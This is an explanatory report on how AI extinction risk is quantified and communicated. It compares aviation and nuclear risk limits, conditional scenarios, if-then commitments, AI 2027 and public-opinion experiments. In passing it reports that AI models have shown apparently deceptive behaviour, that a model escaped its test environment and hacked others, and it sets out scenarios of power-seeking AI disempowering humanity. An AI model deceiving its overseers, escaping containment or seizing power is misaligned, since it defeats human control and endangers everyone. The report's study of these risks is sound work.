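The idea behind the slope, that worse accidents should be rarer, still holds despite all this. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states it as a rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had called for an end to talk of AI doomsday. In his view, the editors had no expertise that could have made them sure enough to dismiss the risk, since wrongly dismissing it would be so disastrous.

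Price also derives a number from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. It is crude partly because he doesn't say what counts as a flight in the case of AI. The running example is 500,000 times the bound if the rest of the century counts as one flight, and about 7,000 times the bound if each year does.

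Price's rule doesn't depend on the number, though, because it sets the bar for taking a risk seriously, which is much lower than the bar for banning the activity. The running example and the superforecasters' 0.38% both clear that lower bar easily. Russell needs a defensible limit to conclude that AI is too dangerous "to allow", while Price needs only the claim that a few tenths of one percent is too much to ignore when everyone could die.

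### Can a belief exceed an engineering limit?

These multiples are open to Giansiracusa's objection that the AI estimates are guesses and the aviation figures are not. Aircraft designers can't observe a rate of one in a billion hours, since a single plane would have to fly for about 114,000 years, so they calculate it from the rates of failures they can measure. In an example from the FAA, a hidden fault is present no more than a thousandth of the time, and the second fault that would make it catastrophic occurs once in a million flight hours. Multiplying these gives a rate of at most one in a billion hours. Tests and maintenance records can support both inputs, and engineers have to look for a common cause that could produce both faults at once.

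Nuclear regulators, though, started with much less to go on. According to the NRC's history, there was no method until 1975 for calculating the safety of reactors already operating near Americans' homes. When the agency's advisory committee asked for numerical goals in 1979, it accepted that decisions would often rest mainly or entirely on engineering judgement, and it wanted the goals as yardsticks for that judgement. Eight years later, with the methods in use, it still wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk".

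British officials met the same resistance. In its report on the tolerability of nuclear risks, HSE recalls that many experts thought the numbers too uncertain to be worth calculating and too difficult for the public to grasp. HSE went ahead because it believed people who worried about industrial risks should have an accurate account of them. This is also a good reason to publish uncertain estimates of AI risk, but the nuclear estimates came from an analysis that other engineers could examine and correct.

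Official numbers can also be less accurate than informed opinions. Price recounts that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards thought the risk was about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. The engineers' guesses were far closer to that rate than the target was, but the engineers had built the shuttle and seen it fly. AI researchers don't have that advantage with superintelligence.

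The uncertainty matters more for some limits than for others. If the estimate in the running example is a hundred times too high, the true risk is still 700 to 7,000 times Russell's limits, but it is well below the NRC's core damage benchmark and HSE's limit for the public. An advocate who says that AI is hundreds of thousands of times too dangerous can therefore admit that the risk estimate is very uncertain, but then has to defend the limit.

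Limits also depend on benefits. The NRC's goals include keeping the risks of nuclear power comparable to, or lower than, those of other ways to generate electricity. Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, and find that government agencies commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers when deciding how much risk to accept. On this view, AI might deserve a looser limit than a power station because it could do more good, although existing limits already make some allowance for benefits. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 is for risks imposed on people in the wider interest of society, and the running example is seven times higher. Anyone defending the difference has to argue that AI is worth more to the public than the industries HSE had in mind, by enough to justify a risk of killing everyone at once.

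Exceeding a limit does not necessarily lead to a shutdown. HSE has estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded its limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of such sites, set out a policy of not forcing operators to reduce risks that were unacceptable only because of how many people one accident could kill. Instead, HSE asked operators to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily and expected larger ones when old plant came up for replacement. The comparison with regulated industries therefore supports asking AI companies to reduce the risk, but Russell's "too dangerous to allow" requires a further argument.

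### Setting limits for AI

To do what Russell asks, a government would need a limit designed for AI and a way to tell whether a company had met it. Researchers distinguish a risk threshold, the maximum probability allowed for a given harm, from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer must have certain safeguards in place. The multiples in this debate are all relative to a risk threshold.

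For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 379 experts in late 2024 how governments should set such limits, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, which Russell, Noetel and Price each do by borrowing from another industry. They also thought that there were no reliable methods for estimating the risks, which would make it hard to tell when a system had crossed a risk threshold. Companies, they thought, might underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay below one. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they took thresholds for granted to some extent, since they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea.

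Behrens and Özcan focus more on who has to prove that a product is safe. In the four industries they examined, a public agency decides what level of risk is acceptable, the company has to show that its product meets that level, and inspectors check. They found that AI developers mostly govern themselves under voluntary commitments. They make nuclear regulation sound stricter than it is by describing the American core damage and large release figures as levels that operators are required to demonstrate, although the NRC decided against using them that way. A legislator who wanted to copy the nuclear model for AI would be copying licences, inspections and detailed rules, with the probabilities as a secondary check on whether the rules are good enough.

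Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose estimating AI risks with probabilistic risk assessment, a method the nuclear industry has used since the 1970s. It traces the pathways by which a system could cause harm, and estimates how likely each one is and how bad the result would be. They argue that current practice in AI relies on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, often without a serious attempt to cover the possible pathways.

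A made-up example shows what this would add to a bare 5%. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build AI capable of overpowering humanity by 2100, a 20% chance that such a system would try, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail and everyone would die. Multiplying the three gives 5%. The inputs are still opinions, and the calculation misses any pathway the assessor didn't think of. But a regulator can ask what evidence supports the 20%, or require a company to test its safeguards against a system that is trying to defeat them. If good tests lowered the estimated chance that safeguards fail from 50% to 5%, the total would fall to 0.5%. The yearly risk would then be about 1 in 15,000, which is still thousands of times over Russell's limits but within the range that HSE tolerates for a member of the public.

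## Do "if this happens" scenarios inform better than a single probability?

The made-up assessment above reached 5% by multiplying the chances of several events, each of which assumed that the earlier ones had happened. A conditional scenario takes one such event, or some other condition, as its starting point. If A is the condition, then

P(catastrophe through A) = P(A) × P(catastrophe given A)

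Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies build AI capable of overpowering humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that everyone dies if they do. The overall risk is then 5%, as in the running example. A conditional scenario gives the second probability but may leave out the first, so an official who hears only "if they build it, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone" hears a number twice the overall risk.

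The formula covers only catastrophes that happen through A, so an analyst who wants the total risk has to add the probability of catastrophes that happen without A. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, for instance, gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. An official who thinks those two cases are equally likely, and ignores intermediate rates of progress, would get an overall chance of 6%.

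### Planning without agreeing on the probability

Imagine two ministers who accept the 10% but disagree about A. One thinks A has a 90% chance of happening and the other thinks 5%, so they put the overall risk at 9% and 0.5%. They can still agree on what to do if A happens. Let B be the benefit of an emergency measure and K its cost, and suppose that both arise only if A happens. The measure is worth adopting if

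P(A) × B > P(A) × K

and P(A) cancels, which leaves B > K. A measure that costs $20 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm passes this test for both ministers.

Preparation is different because the government pays for it whether or not A happens. If preparing costs c, it is worthwhile only when

P(A) × (B − K) > c

If the same measure needs a $5 billion facility that takes years to build, the facility is worth building only if P(A) is more than 6.25%. The first minister would build it and the second would refuse. A conditional scenario therefore lets them settle the emergency plan, but they still need a probability to decide what to spend beforehand. They also need a way to recognise A in time to act.

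### Britain's reasonable worst cases

The British government already plans for emergencies with conditional scenarios. Its *National Risk Register 2026* sets out a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk it covers. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

The register also gives the likelihood of each scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines this as the chance that the worst-case scenario itself happens at least once within two years for malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, or within five years for other risks. For a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill, the likelihood is 5–25%. Officials who prepare for such a pandemic are already acting on a modest probability.

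The running example comes to about 0.35% over five years, which would put it in the second-lowest of the register's five bands (0.2–1%). The superforecasters' estimate comes to about 0.02% and would fall in the lowest band, which covers everything below 0.2%.

But the government doesn't rate AI this way. The guide groups it with climate change and antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk, one that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, and officials assess chronic risks by a separate method. They do consider how AI worsens sudden emergencies such as cyber attacks. But a sudden loss of control over AI would itself be an emergency, so it fits badly in the chronic category.

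### The 65,000 deaths of 2009

On 16 July 2009 Sir Liam Donaldson, the chief medical officer for England, briefed reporters on how many swine flu deaths the health service should plan for. About 30 people in the UK had died by then, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* (2011). Walsh published the six planning figures that night in the BBC's *Time for concern, not panic* (2009).

| | 5% of people fall ill | 10% fall ill | 30% fall ill |
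|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of them die | 3,100 | 6,200 | 19,000 |
| 0.35% of them die | 11,000 | 22,000 | 65,000 |

Every figure in the table is conditional. The largest is the population, about 62 million, multiplied by 30% and then by 0.35%, with no estimate of how likely those two rates were. Walsh stressed that the figures were not predictions, and expected headline writers to pick the biggest number. The Independent did, with the headline *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*, though the article explained that this was a reasonable worst case.

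*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an official review of the response, found that Donaldson had taken great care to explain the difference and that some journalists had reported it responsibly. People still got the impression that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. By 18 March 2010, 457 people were known to have died. The headline figure was 142 times that number, and even the smallest of the six was nearly seven times it. Vaccines and antiviral drugs may have prevented some deaths, but the illness was also milder than the planners had feared. Scientists couldn't tell early on what share of cases was fatal because so many infected people had no symptoms.

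Some of the people Hine interviewed objected to combining the most pessimistic value for every input, because the combination becomes extremely unlikely. If a high illness rate and a high death rate each had an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of both would be 1%. A later planning document, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), combines inputs in the same way. It assumes half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, causing about 750,000 deaths, but describes two such high rates as relatively unlikely to occur together.

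Hine reports that after the pandemic's first wave, modellers produced very accurate forecasts for the second, but officials never used them publicly because they were still focused on the planning assumptions. A parliamentary committee later accepted that the 65,000 figure had been useful to emergency services. Its chair, Andrew Miller, complained in the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) that people think a reasonable worst case is likely to happen. He wanted the public to hear the range of possibilities, how likely each was, and which was most probable.

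Hine suggested that ministers could instead plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. That works for flu because deaths accumulate over weeks. In the running example, the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, and by the time deaths began it could be too late to change course. Officials would have to watch for an earlier sign, such as a dangerous ability in an AI system.

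### If-then commitments

If-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), are based on "if this happens" scenarios. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance, specifies the safeguards any model with that capability would need, and agrees to delay its work if those safeguards aren't ready.

His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The tripwire, his term for the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing such a weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from it. The developer must also protect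 the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not release or even store the model.

People who expect this capability next year and people who expect it never can both agree to the commitment, since the sceptics think it will require little more than some testing. They don't have to agree on P(A), but someone has to determine whether A has happened. The most informative experiment would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build and release a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Developers therefore use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it. A model may also do better with different prompts or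 extra tools, so Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that the tripwire is near. He concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out that a model has crossed it.

A commitment's value also depends on its enforcement. The commitments Karnofsky described in 2024 were voluntary company policies, and he thought they could include an escape clause for when a rival that hasn't made the commitment is close to building a more capable model. He expected regulation to be necessary in the long run. According to the newsletter Transformer, a group of policy researchers has proposed a similar blueprint for governments, which matches particular capabilities or harms to possible responses.

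*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the "if" has already happened. It suggests that someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and models have since done so. The 2020 commitment is imaginary, so nobody broke a promise, but the example is a fair warning about vague conditions. A company could keep finding reasons why a condition like "what looks like deceptive behaviour" hadn't been met.

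### AI 2027

A scenario can also take the form of a story. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional company as it automates its own AI research. The story has two endings. In one, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other, people align AI with human aims, but power passes to a small group of technology oligarchs and US officials.

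*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, made as concrete and quantitative as possible. But 2027 was only the most likely single year (the mode) for the developments it describes. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance of them happening, was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author, admits that the team kept the earlier year partly because it would have been annoying to change. The mode can be far from the median, and it can also be unlikely. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode, but the forecaster still sees an 80% chance that it won't happen that year.

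The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to December 2030. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035, partly because the team had corrected its forecasting model. Newspapers reported a longer delay, from 2027 to the 2030s. The project replied that the newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median and had mistaken results based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. The complaint is fair, although the project had put 2027 in the title of its scenario.

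By August 2026 the forecasts had become slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at 70–90% of the story's pace. At 75%, AI would be able to take over a leading company's coding in mid-2027. The team also admitted that the story was wrong about China, which had not merged its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026. It clarified that its forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They are therefore conditional too, and don't predict what would happen if officials slowed development.

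Ali Farhadi, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times in April 2025 that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. The later comparison with real progress partly addresses his objection, though the forecasters graded their own work. The comparison also covers only the early part of the story, and progress in coding is weak evidence about whether AI would then kill everyone.

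Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the story. Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the paper and was worried about the subject. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He thought the scenario deserved attention but was not convinced that a pause would help.

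In July 2026 the group published a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it was a proposal and not a prediction. A reader who takes it for a forecast may conclude that the problem will be solved.

### Why detail makes a story more believable

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less likely, since one more thing has to come true, but people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would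 then suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

This is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described in a 1983 paper: people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events in it. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension. *AI 2027* supplies many such reasons, so its readers may find extinction by 2030 more likely than if someone had only asked them about it. Some of that increase can be reasonable. An analyst who had never considered an invasion of Poland has learned of a way relations could break down, and should perhaps raise the estimate for a breakdown from any cause. The mistake is to think the particular story is more likely than the outcome it leads to.

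Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely, even when people learn nothing new about it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine watching Jimmy Carter win and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In his results, published in 1978, those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, people who imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team were more inclined to expect an invitation to a major end-of-season game.

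The effect can reverse when the outcome is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a fictitious disease. Doing so made them think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were obscure, such as an inflamed liver. Extinction by AI may be similarly hard to picture. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public because people underestimate exponential growth. However, they infer this from general psychology. A pilot study gives some reason to doubt it, because a loss-of-control story scored highest.

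### When many conditions make a risk look too small

Multiplying probabilities can cause the opposite problem. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the estimate into six steps, each conditional on the ones before.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
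| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until AI permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, the same as in the running example, though for a broader outcome and an earlier date. Five of the six probabilities could each be off by ten points and still look reasonable. Lowering every step by ten points gives 1.6%, while raising the first five by ten points and the last to 100% gives almost 13%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

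The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the danger here the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is an August 2015 analysis by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the fourth should be higher. People who estimate a list of steps tend to forget this, avoid probabilities close to 100%, and overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip a step.

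Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this kind of criticism when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and put the risk at more than 77%. Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave 65%, and the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. The reviewers still disagreed widely even though the report split the risk into steps. But with the steps laid out, an official can see which one the reviewers disagree about and ask for evidence on it, which isn't possible with a single probability.

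Breaking a risk into steps can therefore make it look too small, while telling those steps as a story can make it look too large. A useful check is to estimate the whole risk directly before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the direct estimate is 10% and the steps multiply to 1.6%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, and whoever made them should look for the mistake before giving a minister either number.

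### What a fair scenario includes

A fair conditional scenario defines its condition precisely enough for people to agree on whether it has happened, and includes a date. It gives the probability of the condition, the probability of catastrophe if the condition holds, and the product of the two, along with the source of each estimate. If nobody can estimate one of these probabilities, the scenario should include that fact, because readers will otherwise supply their own number without noticing. A worst case also needs a clear label. A hospital planner needs that figure, but a newspaper reader will take it for a forecast unless the most likely outcome appears beside it.

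For the running example, an adviser could write that there is a 50% chance that by 2100 companies will build AI capable of overpowering humanity, and a 10% chance that everyone dies if they do, which makes the chance of extinction by this route 5%. The adviser should add that in nine out of ten cases where companies build such AI, it does not kill everyone, and describe what might happen in some of those cases. A minister who thinks the 50% is far too high can then replace it with 10%, get a total of 1%, and still use the rest of the scenario.

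## Which framings have been shown to change public opinion?

No published randomised experiment appears to have tested whether aircraft comparisons, expected deaths or safety targets change what people think about AI. The experiments on number formats mostly concern medical risks. Noetel's Australian survey measured what safety standard people expect, but didn't test whether comparing AI with aviation changes their views. The available evidence comes from tests of other messages, such as news articles, headlines and arguments about what AI might do.

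The missing experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could show everyone the running example, then add the aircraft comparison for one group, the 410 million expected deaths for a second and a safety target for a third. They would need a lot of participants, because a single sentence rarely has a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about

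n = 16/d²

people in each. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 400 people per group, and a difference of 0.1 takes 1,600.

Anyone testing these framings would have to decide what counts as changing opinion. A person who reads an alarming article may worry more about AI without wanting a new law, or may want the law but care much more about the cost of housing. The worry may also be gone by the following month.

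### Concern about the risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

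Participants also rated the impact each outcome would have if it happened, and scored existential disasters about the same as immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The scale stopped at ten, so it couldn't capture how much worse extinction would be. Still, the result gives advocates reason to doubt that they can persuade people mainly by describing the size of the disaster.

Tone makes some difference to how people rate AI risk. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about AI risk, a hopeful one about ways to reduce it, a mixture of the two, or none of these. The fearful article raised ratings of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers also found it less credible, which offset part of the effect. The student wrote only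 one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. The student also advises caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, including a warning that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons in power. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI, the question closest to extinction. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a real change.

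The other 718 participants read neutral descriptions of AI, some of which used human terms such as "think". The wording made little difference, and Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. If that also holds for probabilities, an advocate would gain more by explaining why the risk might be 5% than by rephrasing the figure. This is only weak evidence, though, because describing software in human terms is very different from comparing it with a plane crash.

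Quoting experts' estimates may lower concern. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants gave their p(doom), assuming humanity develops very advanced AI, before and after reading one of eleven arguments. In the main round, 65% kept the same answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

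The argument from expert opinion, that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on human extinction, did worst. Participants' starting estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, and a commenter on the results suggested that the experts' lower number lowered their estimates. Someone who starts at 11% and then hears the running example learns that the experts are less worried. An aircraft comparison might prevent this by making 5% sound intolerable, or it might draw more attention to the lower number.

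The AI Impacts poll is too small to settle which arguments change people's opinions. If AI Impacts divided the main sample evenly, only about 45 people saw each argument. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It raised participants' p(doom) more than two of the real arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling.

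The same project's result on counterarguments looks more robust. In the first round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Without the objections, estimates moved upward overall. Most experiments on AI messages show people only one side, so they probably overstate a message's effect in public debate, where someone will answer it.

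At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then the host put counterarguments to him for about 35. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment still rose from 50% to 70%, though the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees chose between seven bands, so the median could only move from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Of the 89, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

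Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the paper. The survey also asked attendees to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the 70% is a conditional estimate.

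The most relevant evidence on framing risk as expected deaths comes from an experiment led by Tabi Ward and reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. In the experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but those with a single victim raised it significantly more.

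This fits the charity experiment with the hungry girl in Mali. It suggests that "410 million expected deaths" may persuade poorly because readers can't picture a victim, although Ward's statistics did not involve expected values. The most compelling story in Ward's experiment was about a hypothetical future victim of a nerve agent, so a story about one victim can be compelling even if the disaster hasn't happened.

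### Support for a policy

Worry about AI only weakly increases support for regulation. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom first read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks. On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points compared with a control group, but raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits increased support for development but did not reduce support for regulation.

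This is the largest experiment here that measured support for regulation after people read a full-length article, but the article covered job losses, surveillance, medical errors and schooling, which most people find easier to imagine than extinction. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article and no equivalent rule, so the remaining readers may have been more attentive than the control group.

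A framing device is usually a sentence long, so an earlier experiment that tested a single sentence may be a better guide to its effect. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues reported that 58% of people who received no message supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read one sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and could spell the end of humanity. Some participants also saw images of robots and digital assistants. A difference of three percentage points would hardly change the politics of AI.

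The kind of policy matters too. The Oxford dissertation measured support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support, and the differences between them were not significant. The hopeful article had the highest average, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. The fearful article did best at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development. This pattern supports Sandman's point about people who think nothing can be done. An advocate who wants a regulator may do better to explain what the regulator would do than to make a 5% risk sound more frightening.

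Noah Wilson reports much larger effects. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts: a summary of experts' worries, an explanation of how AI can pursue its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But the study had no control group, and Wilson asked people how the text had changed their views instead of measuring those views before and after. Having just read a warning, participants could easily guess which answer he hoped for. The first 20 were his friends and family.

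The story about losing control scored highest, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). With 25 readers per text, the formula above implies that a comparison of any two had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a few paragraphs. Cohen's f, which was 0.228 for concern, measures how much the four texts' results differed from each other in Wilson's analysis. It would have been zero if all four had made everyone far more worried by the same amount, so it is not evidence for Wilson's claim that the texts had a moderate impact.

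Making a risk feel close is another way to raise concern. Choi reported in 2023 that people perceived more risk from AI when they read that its effects would come soon. The words "by 2100" in the running example may therefore weaken it. But making a risk feel closer doesn't reliably increase support for a policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments in which people used AI to help write personalised scenarios, one about science funding and the other about satellite cybersecurity. Compared with reading an expert's account, this made the risks feel closer by similar amounts, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment concerned AI catastrophe, but an advocate can't assume that a comparison that makes the danger feel close will also win support for a law.

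### Priority against other issues

Survey respondents can support a policy without giving up anything for it. When people have to rank problems, they tend to put AI low on the list. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

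The same researchers, from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, then looked for messages that might move AI up the list. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

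This method reliably ranks messages by preference, but respondents only compared them with one another, so the results can't show whether the top message changes opinion or the bottom one fails to. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Weapons of mass destruction also outscored existential risk, so the prospect of mass death probably wasn't what put respondents off.

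Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation, and their abstract overstates their result. It describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six. Their strategy also works only if the rules people demand out of concern for jobs or children also guard against catastrophe. They accept that this might not happen, and that a campaign could produce only age limits on chatbots.

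In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions to messages. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends a narrative that worked with both sexes and both ideologies. The narrative begins with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then turns to emerging ones, such as an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and leaves future catastrophe until the end. An advocate following this advice would not open with a probability of extinction, though focus groups are too small and informal to establish that the order matters.

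Talking about extinction doesn't seem to distract people from the damage AI is already doing. Critics have long argued that it does, and Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. In the second, people who read existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third, larger experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

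### Comparisons with other dangers

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known public comparison of AI with other risks, a one-sentence statement signed by leading scientists and company heads. The signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

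Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up survey that asked a new sample for their reasons. About 31% disagreed with the statement this time. Of these, 36% (about 11% of the whole sample) said other priorities were more important, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison with risks such as nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad".

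The survey does not establish that the comparison backfired. Rethink Priorities points out that someone can deny that AI is as serious as nuclear war and still want governments to reduce the risk. Everyone in the survey also saw the same sentence, so nobody knows how many would have agreed if it had ended after "global priority". Researchers could find out by showing half of a new sample the shorter version.

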